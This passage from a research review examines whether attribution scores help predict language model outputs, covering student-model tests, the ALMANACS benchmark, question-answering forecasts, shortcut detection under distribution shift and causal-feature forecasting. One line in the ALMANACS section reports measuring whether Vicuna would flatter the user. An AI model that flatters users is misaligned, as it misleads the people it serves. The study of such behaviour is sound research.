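| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Attention helped by about 2 points throughout, integrated gradients helped by up to 1 point, and LIME and the gradient norm made little difference. The code for the answer did not help, which is reassuring about the test.

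With 2,000 reviews and attention highlights, the student agreed with the teacher 95.2% of the time. A student that labelled every review correctly would agree only 93.5% of the time, so this student must have reproduced at least a quarter of the teacher's mistakes. It had therefore learned something about this particular teacher. It is less certain that it learned this from the highlights, because the student with 8,000 reviews and no highlights reached 94.9% and must also have reproduced some mistakes. The highlights might have helped simply by teaching the student which words express an opinion, which would be useful for imitating any good classifier.

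Attention highlights on 2,000 reviews helped about as much as the teacher's outputs on another 6,000. Someone who can run the model may find it easier to collect more outputs than to compute scores.

Comparing attribution highlights only against no highlights can also exaggerate what the scores contribute. For an LSTM student without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%. Random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on which tokens were highlighted.

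LIME's poor result is surprising because it did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion measures from *ERASER*, which Pruthi and colleagues computed for the same teacher. They suggest that LIME does well on these measures because it fits its scores to texts with missing words, much like the texts the measures use. The rankings from the student tests had an average correlation of only 0.39 with those from the deletion measures. A method that identifies which words to delete from one review may therefore be little help in predicting the teacher's output on another.

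#### Maps that depend on the answer

A more recent test with student models shows how easily this kind of experiment can stop testing prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) trained student models to translate German, French and Arabic into English. They gave each student attribution maps showing how strongly each source word contributed to each word of the translation. Maps from attention, value zeroing and a gradient method applied to internal activations improved the translations most.

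However, the student also received these maps at test time, and computing a map requires the finished translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the results only to compare attribution methods.

Their results also suggest why attention succeeded. They trained another network to reconstruct the maps from the source text and the translation. The maps it could reproduce most accurately were also the most useful to the students, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. So attention highlights may help a student partly because they suit the way such networks compute, which would not make them more informative to a person. This can't fully explain the film review results, where attention highlights also helped the LSTM that had no attention mechanism.

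### ALMANACS

The benchmark *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) tested attribution scores on language models answering yes/no questions. The questions cover 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. Each topic has 15 templates, short scenarios with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions, and some test phrases never appear in training.

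The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor cannot succeed just by knowing the right answer and assuming that the model knows it too. Mills and colleagues also chose templates on which it was hard to generalise from the training questions to the test questions.

The predictor was GPT-4. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the model's probability of answering "yes" to each. In some conditions it also received explanations of those ten answers, but never an explanation of the answer it had to forecast. The error was the KL divergence between the forecast and the model's actual probabilities, where zero is perfect. A forecast of 50% when the true probability is 70% gives an error of about 0.08. The average errors were:

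| Forecast | Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) | Vicuna (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on the text | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with attention scores | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Neither kind of score reduced the average error. Integrated gradients improved the forecasts for Flan-Alpaca on five topics and worsened them on four. For Vicuna, they improved the forecasts on three topics and worsened them on eight. Most of these differences were 0.01 or 0.02. On questions testing whether Vicuna would flatter the user, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.07.

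GPT-4 received only a list of the 25 tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, without the scores themselves. If a scenario about a job applicant mentioned a degree and a dismissal, a list containing both words would not show which one favoured "yes". The result counts against this use of attribution, but a list that included the scores' signs and sizes might have worked better. The two language models are also small and date from 2023.

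### One word or a whole sentence

In June 2026, Hong and Roth varied the format of the explanation, which *ALMANACS* had kept fixed. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that includes questions the passage cannot answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions in each pair. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's second answer from its first, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

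The researchers produced the explanations by using MExGen to find the highest-scoring sentence in the passage and the highest-scoring word within that sentence, then inserting each into a fixed template. In one example, the question asks who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The word explanation states that the most important token is "Arthur". The sentence explanation quotes the whole sentence about Woolf's invention of 1804 and his patent of 1805.

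For comparison, Hong and Roth also tested chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. These are the changes in the share of forecasts that exactly matched the model's answer, in percentage points:

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
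| The same evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming the top token did not help. For Llama, it corrected 58 forecasts and made 62 correct ones wrong. In the example, naming "Arthur" as important adds nothing because the predictor has already been given the answer "Arthur Woolf". Even explanations that named three tokens raised accuracy by less than 2 points over forecasts without an explanation.

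*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) also found an advantage for larger units. It compared single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer phrases that connect one part of the input to another, such as a claim and its evidence, and found that the phrase pairs were the most useful to an automated predictor. However, the predictor also received explanations of the test inputs, so the finding doesn't show that phrase pairs help with inputs that have no explanation.

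#### What the sentence gives away

Much of the seemingly large gain from quoting a sentence probably comes from the passage rather than the scores. According to the prompts in Hong and Roth's appendix, GPT-5-mini received the first question, the model's answer and the second question, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gave it part of the text that all three models had read when they answered. A predictor that reads about Woolf's invention of 1804 can answer a follow-up question about it, and any competent model would probably give the same answer.

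Hong and Roth ran a control with randomly chosen sentences from the passage, using Llama only. Random sentences raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so the scores selected more useful sentences than chance would. But the top sentence is usually the one that answers the first question, and the second question may well concern the same part of the passage, especially since crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to resemble answerable ones. A fairer control would use the sentence most similar to the first question, which can be found without running the model. If that sentence helped as much, the attribution scores would have added nothing.

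Another of their controls, run only on chain-of-thought, directly tests whether an explanation is specific to the model that produced it. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answer. Each model's own reasoning helped most, but another model's reasoning produced between 79% and 98% of that gain. For example, Qwen's reasoning raised accuracy in predicting Llama's answers by 22.8 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own reasoning.

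One of their examples shows how this can happen. The second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini forecast a date. When it saw the model's reasoning about the first question, which mentioned that the passage discusses only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly forecast that the model would call the second question unanswerable. The useful information was a fact about the passage, and it would have helped GPT-5-mini forecast the answer of any of the three models.

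Repeating the swap with quoted sentences would show how much of their gain is specific to a model. A quoted sentence contains none of the model's own words, so its only information about the model is that the method selected it. The model-specific share of the gain is therefore probably no larger than for chain-of-thought.

A test with trained students gave a similar result. Hong and Roth trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate each of the three models, both with and without training it to write the explanations too. At test time, the student had the passage and the second question. Training on top sentences changed its accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen, so the gain disappeared. Training on chain-of-thought still raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Unlike GPT-5-mini, the student has the passage, and it learns from explanations during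 training instead of reading one alongside the question. Either difference could explain the result, but it is what one would expect if the quoted sentence had helped GPT-5-mini mainly by supplying text from the passage.

The effect of the top sentence also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the top sentence raised prediction accuracy for Llama by only 3.9 points, while chain-of-thought still raised it by 17.9. Given the same quoted sentence, the two predictors made the same forecast on 29% of the questions.

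The results for the rewritten explanations fit this account. GPT-4o mini condensed the evidence to what mattered for the first answer, which removed details that might have answered the second question, and most of the gain disappeared. The results for the combined explanations fit less well. These explanations contained the whole sentence plus one word, yet the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 8.9 points. Adding the word made no difference for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5-mini may have focused on the named word. If so, a small change in wording can roughly halve the apparent value of the same scores.

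### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also ignore the explanations and answer the question on its own. Poché and colleagues studied this in September 2026 with classifiers for six datasets, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies labelled by profession. The predictor read 20 texts and the classifier's output for each, with or without word scores, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 more. They repeated this with 50 random selections of texts and four language models as predictors. As in their other experiments, half of the texts were ones the classifier got wrong.

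Adding LIME scores produced a small but statistically significant gain when Qwen 3.5 was the predictor. It made no significant difference with Gemma 4 or Phi-4, and it made Llama 3.1 significantly worse. In a comparison of ten attribution methods with Qwen 3.5, LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

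On the IMDb film reviews, the predictors were evidently judging the reviews themselves rather than predicting the classifier's answers. Even without any examples, all four agreed with the correct label more than 90% of the time, but they agreed with the classifier only about half the time, because it had misclassified half of the reviews. Across all the datasets, adding examples or explanations to the prompt left most predictions unchanged.

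Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered its accuracy. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Other information is more useful to a predictor when the right answer is unclear.

#### Hidden class names

One possible fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2", so that the predictor has to work out from the examples what each label means. An explanation can then help just by revealing those meanings. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that only names the class, for instance by associating "Class_0" with "surgeon", and contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions.

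With hidden names, this empty explanation raised accuracy by 13.8 points over prompts without explanations and by 2.2 points over the best real method in the comparison. With visible names, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which was not significant.

The comparison used concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal features with typical words. Attribution scores could also leak labels, for example by highlighting "teeth" in a dentist's biography. The leak would probably be smaller, because the predictor can already read "teeth" in the text. Still, a gain with hidden names is hard to interpret without an empty explanation as a baseline.

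*ALMANACS* avoids both problems because its questions have no correct answers and the predictor forecasts the probability that the model will answer "yes". Its finding of no gain is therefore more informative than a similar result on film reviews.

### What a null result rules out

When scores fail to improve forecasts, the cause may be the scores themselves, how the researchers presented them, or the predictor. Some of these experiments include checks that help distinguish these causes.

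Mills and colleagues checked their predictor, GPT-4, by replacing the language model it had to predict with a simple formula that gave each of the five blanks a fixed weight, so that they could write explanations that were certain to be true. Without an explanation, GPT-4's error was 0.54. A rough description of which blanks mattered most, and which phrases favoured "yes" or "no", reduced it to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation of a template, so an inability to understand explanations is unlikely to have caused the null result.

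The check does not rule out the format as a cause of failure, because the descriptions gave the direction of each effect and covered the whole template, while a list of 25 unsigned tokens does neither. Giving GPT-4 such a list for the formula would have tested the format, since a complicated model could not then explain any failure.

They also had ten people make the same kind of forecasts for five of the topics, each working for 40 hours. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped the people either, but the token lists did help them on hiring decisions, where they had not helped GPT-4. GPT-4 forecast better than the people on almost every topic, with or without explanations, so it is less likely that its results missed a benefit that only a more capable predictor would show.

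The studies with people are weaker evidence. Some of the students in Hase and Bansal found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult while predicting. The groups were also too small for modest gains to be detected. If the 30 crowdworkers in Pruthi and colleagues were evenly divided, each group made about 200 forecasts. Even if all the workers were equally good, an accuracy based on 200 forecasts would have a standard error of about 3 points. The largest gain for a BERT student in the table above was 2.6 points, and that took 2,000 reviews. A gain of that size could not have been detected in a group of ten people who had each read 40 explained reviews.

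The student experiments provide the clearest evidence about the scores themselves. Pruthi and colleagues varied only which tokens were highlighted, keeping the student, the training method and the number of highlighted tokens the same for every attribution method. Attention helped and LIME did not, and the format or the predictor is unlikely to explain that difference. They also showed that the test is sensitive to the quality of highlights. As they randomly removed more of the highlights made by people, the students' accuracy fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.72 between accuracy and the amount removed.

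Poché and colleagues could not distinguish the results of ten methods, which by the same reasoning suggests a problem with the predictor or the task. Those methods disagree about which words matter, so a predictor that relied on the scores should have done better with some than with others. However, the ten did not include attention, which had worked best for the students. All the predictors were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so a stronger one might make more use of the same scores.

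A positive result shows that scores carry information about a particular model only if they beat both random scores and scores computed from a different model, in the same format and with the same predictor. Pruthi and colleagues compared scores only with random ones. Hong and Roth compared attributions with random selection, but swapped models only for chain-of-thought. Until someone swaps attribution scores between models, even the largest gains may come from information about the text rather than the model.

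## Predicting behaviour under distribution shift

Attribution scores from one familiar prompt are a weak basis for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar data. In *ALMANACS*, they did not improve predictions even though only some of the phrases in the test questions were new. Researchers who study larger shifts therefore pool scores from many inputs, infer a rule that the model seems to follow, and use that rule to predict its behaviour.

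Suppose a model rates film reviews, and directors' names receive high attribution scores in many of them. A researcher could infer that the model relies partly on names, and predict that it will do badly on reviews of films by new directors. A score for "Eastwood" can't directly support that prediction, because the new reviews don't mention him. The prediction can also be wrong even if every score is accurate, because the model may use another rule when a review contains no familiar name.

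### Ranking models from ten examples

Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested this approach on groups of models that performed about equally well on familiar data but not on new data. They tried to rank the models by their accuracy on the new data after seeing only ten examples of it:

1. Suspect a shortcut that would work on the familiar data and fail on the new data.
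2. Compute attribution scores for each model's answers to the ten examples.
3. Combine the scores of the relevant tokens into a number that should be higher for models that rely more on the shortcut.
4. Average this number over the ten examples, and predict that the models with the highest averages will do worst.

Their first test used synthetic data. In the training sentences, a grammatical feature such as an adjective always appeared together with the word "the", so a model could learn to look for either. In the new sentences the two came apart, and only the grammatical feature indicated the right label. The number in step 3 was:

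reliance on the shortcut = −(sum of the scores of the feature word and the two tokens on each side of it)

This formula leaves out the score of "the". It is based on the assumption that a model with low scores around the adjective must be relying on something else. If the scores in that window add up to 0.6 for one model and 0.2 for another, the formula predicts that the second will do worse.

For each grammatical feature, Singhal and colleagues compared five versions of RoBERTa, which had seen different small amounts of the new kind of data in training. They repeated the test with hundreds of random draws of ten examples. The simplest alternative to attribution is to count how many of the ten examples each model gets right. The shares of pairs that each method ranked correctly, in percent, were:

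| Ranking based on | Irregular past verb | Main verb ending in -ing | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 90.9 | 94.5 | 89.9 |
| Model's confidence | 50.9 | 58.0 | 50.5 |
| LIME | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
| SHAP | 90.6 | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 89.2 | 92.1 | 87.4 |

LIME did best in all three columns, though its lead over accuracy was statistically significant only for irregular verbs and adjectives. Integrated gradients did worse than accuracy in all three.

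The scores were most useful for ranking models with nearly equal accuracy. When two models had true accuracies of 95% and 98%, ranking them by score was always right, while ranking them by accuracy on ten examples was right only 58% of the time. Ten examples are too few to separate such models, because both would answer all ten correctly about half the time if their errors were independent (0.95¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.49).

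These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew how the dataset worked, and the models in each group differed mainly in how much of the new data they had seen. A ranking also doesn't show how accurate each model will be. A single model's average is of little use without other models to compare it with.

### Choosing the right shortcut

Singhal and colleagues then used two established datasets. HANS tests models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many such models learn to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears inside the first. That answer is wrong for "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists", which does not imply "The doctors ran". PAWS tests models that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs with swapped words, such as "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and "What factors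 cause a bad person to become good?"

Because nobody could be sure which tokens would be most revealing, they tried several ways of combining the scores. With SHAP, which worked best here, the shares of pairs ranked correctly, in percent, were:

| New data | Accuracy on ten examples | Best combination of scores | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, swapped words | 88.7 | 91.4 | 56.6 to 76.2 |
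| HANS, second sentence is a run of words from the first | 90.6 | 91.3 | 50.4 to 69.2 |
| HANS, second sentence is a clause of the first | 81.6 | 87.1 | 50.6 to 75.2 |

Only three of the 15 combinations beat accuracy, one on each dataset. All three targeted the suspected shortcut, for example by using the score of "Unless" in the sentence about the doctors. But even when the suspicion was correct, the result depended on the formula. On PAWS, the average score of the swapped words ranked 91.4% of pairs correctly, while the difference between the highest scores of the swapped words in the two sentences ranked 76.2% correctly. Both formulas express the same idea, and a developer would have had to choose between them before knowing which worked better. Singhal and colleagues consider accuracy on the ten examples more reliable when the developer knows little about the shift.

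The method was worse at comparing different types of model. One combination of scores ranked a RoBERTa model and an ELECTRA model in the wrong order in every draw of ten PAWS examples, but ranked a different RoBERTa model and the same ELECTRA model correctly 99.6% of the time. The scores differed consistently between the types of model, but the difference had no fixed relation to accuracy. Pooling over more examples would not help, because it would produce the same wrong order.

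### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The planted-shortcut tests on text don't show whether developers could use heatmaps to discover a shortcut they didn't already suspect, because the researchers knew which tokens to look for. The best evidence on unknown shortcuts comes from image classifiers, so it applies only indirectly to language models.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on photographs of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals. Most attribution methods correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

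The researchers also asked 54 people to rate whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With heatmaps from plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model. They rejected models with other faults more decisively, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A warning would be most valuable when a shortcut works on all the available images, but in that case there are no wrong predictions to notice.

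Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the shortcut harder to find. One of their networks estimated children's developmental stage from X-rays of the hand. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to associate the tag with that group. There are then three situations to consider:

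- An engineer who suspects the tag can examine an X-ray that contains it. The heatmaps highlighted the tag, so they could confirm the suspicion.
- An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only X-rays without it. The heatmaps then have no tag to highlight, and the researchers concluded that they gave no reliable warning.
- An engineer with a sound network may examine an X-ray with a tag. The heatmaps often highlighted the tag even though the network ignored it, which is a false alarm.

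A blurred background was an even harder shortcut to detect. None of the attribution methods revealed it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

The conclusion about unsuspected shortcuts needs some qualification for the tag. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced heatmaps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to those for a sound one. But an engineer who has only the faulty network cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, but it too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut.

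The 2022 experiments also included 200 participants, some of whom were warned about possible shortcuts. The median rating of a faulty model was 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, with or without the warning, and 4 without any explanation. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Participants rejected it only if they had received the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which measured the model's reliance on named concepts.

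An unsuspected shortcut might be easier to notice in text, because a heatmap shades particular words. However, the shortcut in the synthetic test was "the", and attribution methods often give misplaced scores to common words. A reader who saw "the" highlighted would probably dismiss it as noise, and some skip lists would hide it.

### Learning the rule from labelled examples

A program can also learn which patterns of scores go with mistakes, so that nobody has to guess the shortcut. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, did this for a RoBERTa model trained to answer questions from SQuAD. They computed LIME or SHAP scores for each question and passage from a new source, then added up the scores by part of speech, separately for the question and the passage. One total might cover all the proper nouns in the question. They trained a random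 forest, which combines many decision trees, on 500 labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

These totals can apply to questions with entirely different words. If the model tends to be wrong when names in the question have low scores, the forecaster can use this pattern for names that have never come up before. The shares of correct forecasts, in percent, were:

| New data | Model's confidence | Random forest without scores | Random forest with LIME scores |
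|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with misleading sentences | 62.6 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| TriviaQA, questions about text from the web | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| HotpotQA, questions that may need several facts | 63.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 |

The middle column is the important comparison because its random forest received the same kinds of information about the text and the model's confidence, but no attribution scores. Adding the scores improved the forecasts by 6.7 percentage points on the misleading sentences and by about one point on the other two datasets. The misleading sentences resemble the questions by design, so whether the model took account of the names in the question was probably more informative there than for ordinary questions.

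The gain is large enough to be useful when a system can decline to answer. On the misleading sentences, the quarter of answers that the random forest rated most likely to be correct had an average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 92.3 when the forest used LIME scores and 82.9 when it didn't. But the LIME scores come from questions the model has already answered, so they help predict only whether an answer is right. The method also needs several hundred labelled examples from the new source, although Ye and Durrett found that a random forest trained on one new source sometimes worked on another.

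### Whether scores stay faithful on unfamiliar text

Both approaches compute scores on the new data, so they depend on the scores being faithful there. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) examined this in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, using BERT models trained on one collection of reviews and tested on others. They measured faithfulness with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in which higher is better. In many cases the results improved on unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected them to get worse.

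The improvement was often misleading, because random scores improved too. A model trained on single sentences from film reviews shows why the comparison matters. These are its comprehensiveness results, with full-length film reviews as the unfamiliar data:

| Scores | Familiar sentences | Unfamiliar reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Attention | 0.22 | 0.34 |
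| Attention × gradient | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Integrated gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.28, but its lead over random scores shrank from 0.07 to 0.05. In other cases the lead disappeared. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments classified grocery reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and attention had 0.22. The exception was attention multiplied by its gradient, which beat random scores and every other method on all the datasets. So some scores remain informative under shift, at least by deletion measures.

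A few reviews suggest how training affected the scores. In "Work great and sound good", the models trained on music and instrument reviews gave the most importance to "sound good", while a model trained on grocery reviews focused on "Work great". In a grocery review, the grocery model focused on "Delicious", while the other two relied on general words such as "good" and "would recommend". A list of important words from one kind of review can therefore omit words that matter to another model and include words that rarely appear in the new data.

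A heatmap can also look normal when a model is far outside its training data. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues gave the same pictures of clothing to two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits, and compared the heatmaps. With plain gradients, the heatmaps had a visual similarity of 0.70, where 1 means identical, but their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.001. Someone judging by eye could easily miss that one of the networks had never seen clothing.

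### Attention patterns across many models

A more ambitious forecast would use only familiar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted this with 270 small Transformers, which they trained to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

- counting: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones;
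- nesting: the numbers are equal, and at no point do the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave different answers. The string)( is an example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

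A model that counts accepts the string, and a model that checks nesting rejects it because of the −1 at position 3.

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but this accuracy gave little indication of which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and another 18 judged a string by its first bracket. Those 18 could not have been using the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, where it would often have failed.

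Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separated positions like the third one above from the rest. They measured each head's attention at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A head qualified if its weights separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

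To compare this with what one could predict without looking at attention, they used information about some models to forecast the behaviour of others. The results below are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Information about the model | Similar models held out | Models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
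| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models with familiar settings, the number of layers and other training settings predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention was more useful when the combination of settings was new, because the settings alone then predicted the rule little better than guessing.

The second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The training sentences fit two possible rules, which were to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or to move the main one. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Models with an attention head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to apply the second rule to unfamiliar ones.

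Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the second rule, and these made up 85% of all the models that followed it. About 53 of the 79 models therefore followed the second rule, so always predicting it would have been correct for about 67% of models. Predicting it only for models with the head would have been modestly better, at about 72%.

The researchers made these forecasts by summarising how individual attention heads behaved over many inputs, rather than by reading one prompt's heatmap. They worked out what the pattern meant by comparing many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could check. A developer with one large language model usually has no such set of models to compare. One heatmap also can't show whether a pattern holds on 80% of inputs, and averaging scores over heads could hide the pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial, and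 that similar patterns will be harder to find when nobody knows the possible rules in advance.

### Prediction without causal faithfulness

The most surprising result concerned what the qualifying heads did. Li and colleagues replaced the bracket models' attention with equal weights on all earlier tokens and tested them again. They distinguished two types of head by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings:

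- Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, so the attention had been supporting the rule.
- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the last bracket is also at one. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so the attention had been suppressing it.

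Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Finding a sign-matching head was therefore a good reason to predict that a model would follow the rule, even though the head interfered with the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetics research that links red hair to painkiller tolerance, where the link can support a prediction whether or not the hair itself has any effect.

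In the question experiment, ablating the heads hardly changed the models' behaviour, so the pattern predicted the rule without supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues say the suppression in the bracket models proves that such cases exist, but they do not present it as a general result.

The ablations also raise a problem for causal explanations. Setting the attention weights equal reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. The models may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on others. The experiment ablated attention, not tokens, so the results may not hold for token scores, but they are a reason to doubt that a small ablation effect on familiar prompts will remain small elsewhere.

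Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They forecast whether a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would answer correctly after changes that should not affect the answer. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and the change replaced dollars with another currency. Their most successful method works roughly as follows:

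1. Propose the steps that a correct solution requires, such as checking whether the price is below the upper limit.
2. Find the part of the model's internal state that carries the result of a step, by copying it between familiar prompts and checking that the output changes as expected.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the same part of its state into runs on familiar prompts.
4. Count how often the output is what the copied result should produce. The more often this happens, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

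The AUC values for separating correct answers from wrong ones in the price task were:

| Forecast based on | Dollars | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier reading the state at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the causal feature | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The classifier was the best of the three on familiar prompts, but most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the currency changed. The causal feature lost much less. Huang and colleagues found that copying causal features gave the best forecasts in eight of ten such shifts across five tasks. Confidence did better on one set of longer prompts, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.860.

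The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule. A side effect of training can reveal this if training tends to produce it along with the rule. Their forecasts became less accurate when the training settings changed, as one would expect if that link had weakened. Huang and colleagues predict which answers from one model will be wrong. When the prompts change, a feature that merely accompanies correct answers can stop doing so, so a feature the model uses to work out the answer is more likely to remain informative.

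Causal features require someone to propose the right steps in advance, which is much easier for comparing prices than for a general exam. On exam questions with a distracting addition, the causal method had an AUC of 0.810, only slightly better than the 0.770 from confidence. The method also requires access to the model's internal state and several extra runs for each new prompt. It does not use token scores, which would be a poor substitute because a high score for the upper limit in a dollar prompt cannot show whether the model will still compare the price with that limit when the currency changes.

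## Other ways to predict the same behaviour

Anyone who can run a model can test its response to a new prompt directly. A forecast from attribution scores is useful only if it takes less work than this test or if the test is impossible. It also has to outperform forecasts that don't use scores, such as guessing from the original prompt and response, asking the model to explain itself, or checking its accuracy on a few examples of the new data. Under distribution shift, most attribution scores did not outperform the accuracy check.

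### Reading the transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured how well a language model can predict the effects of prompt edits just by reading. They first needed many edits with known effects, so they built a system called CHIVE, in which another language model acts as an investigator:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
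2. Have the investigator read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviours.
3. Have it edit each prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect 30 responses to each edited version, and measure how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed max and min to a and b. The calculation had not changed, so the names had caused the mistake.

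Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into questions about whether an edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They excluded edits that had changed it by between 15 and 50 points, which is sensible because the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points with 30 responses per version.

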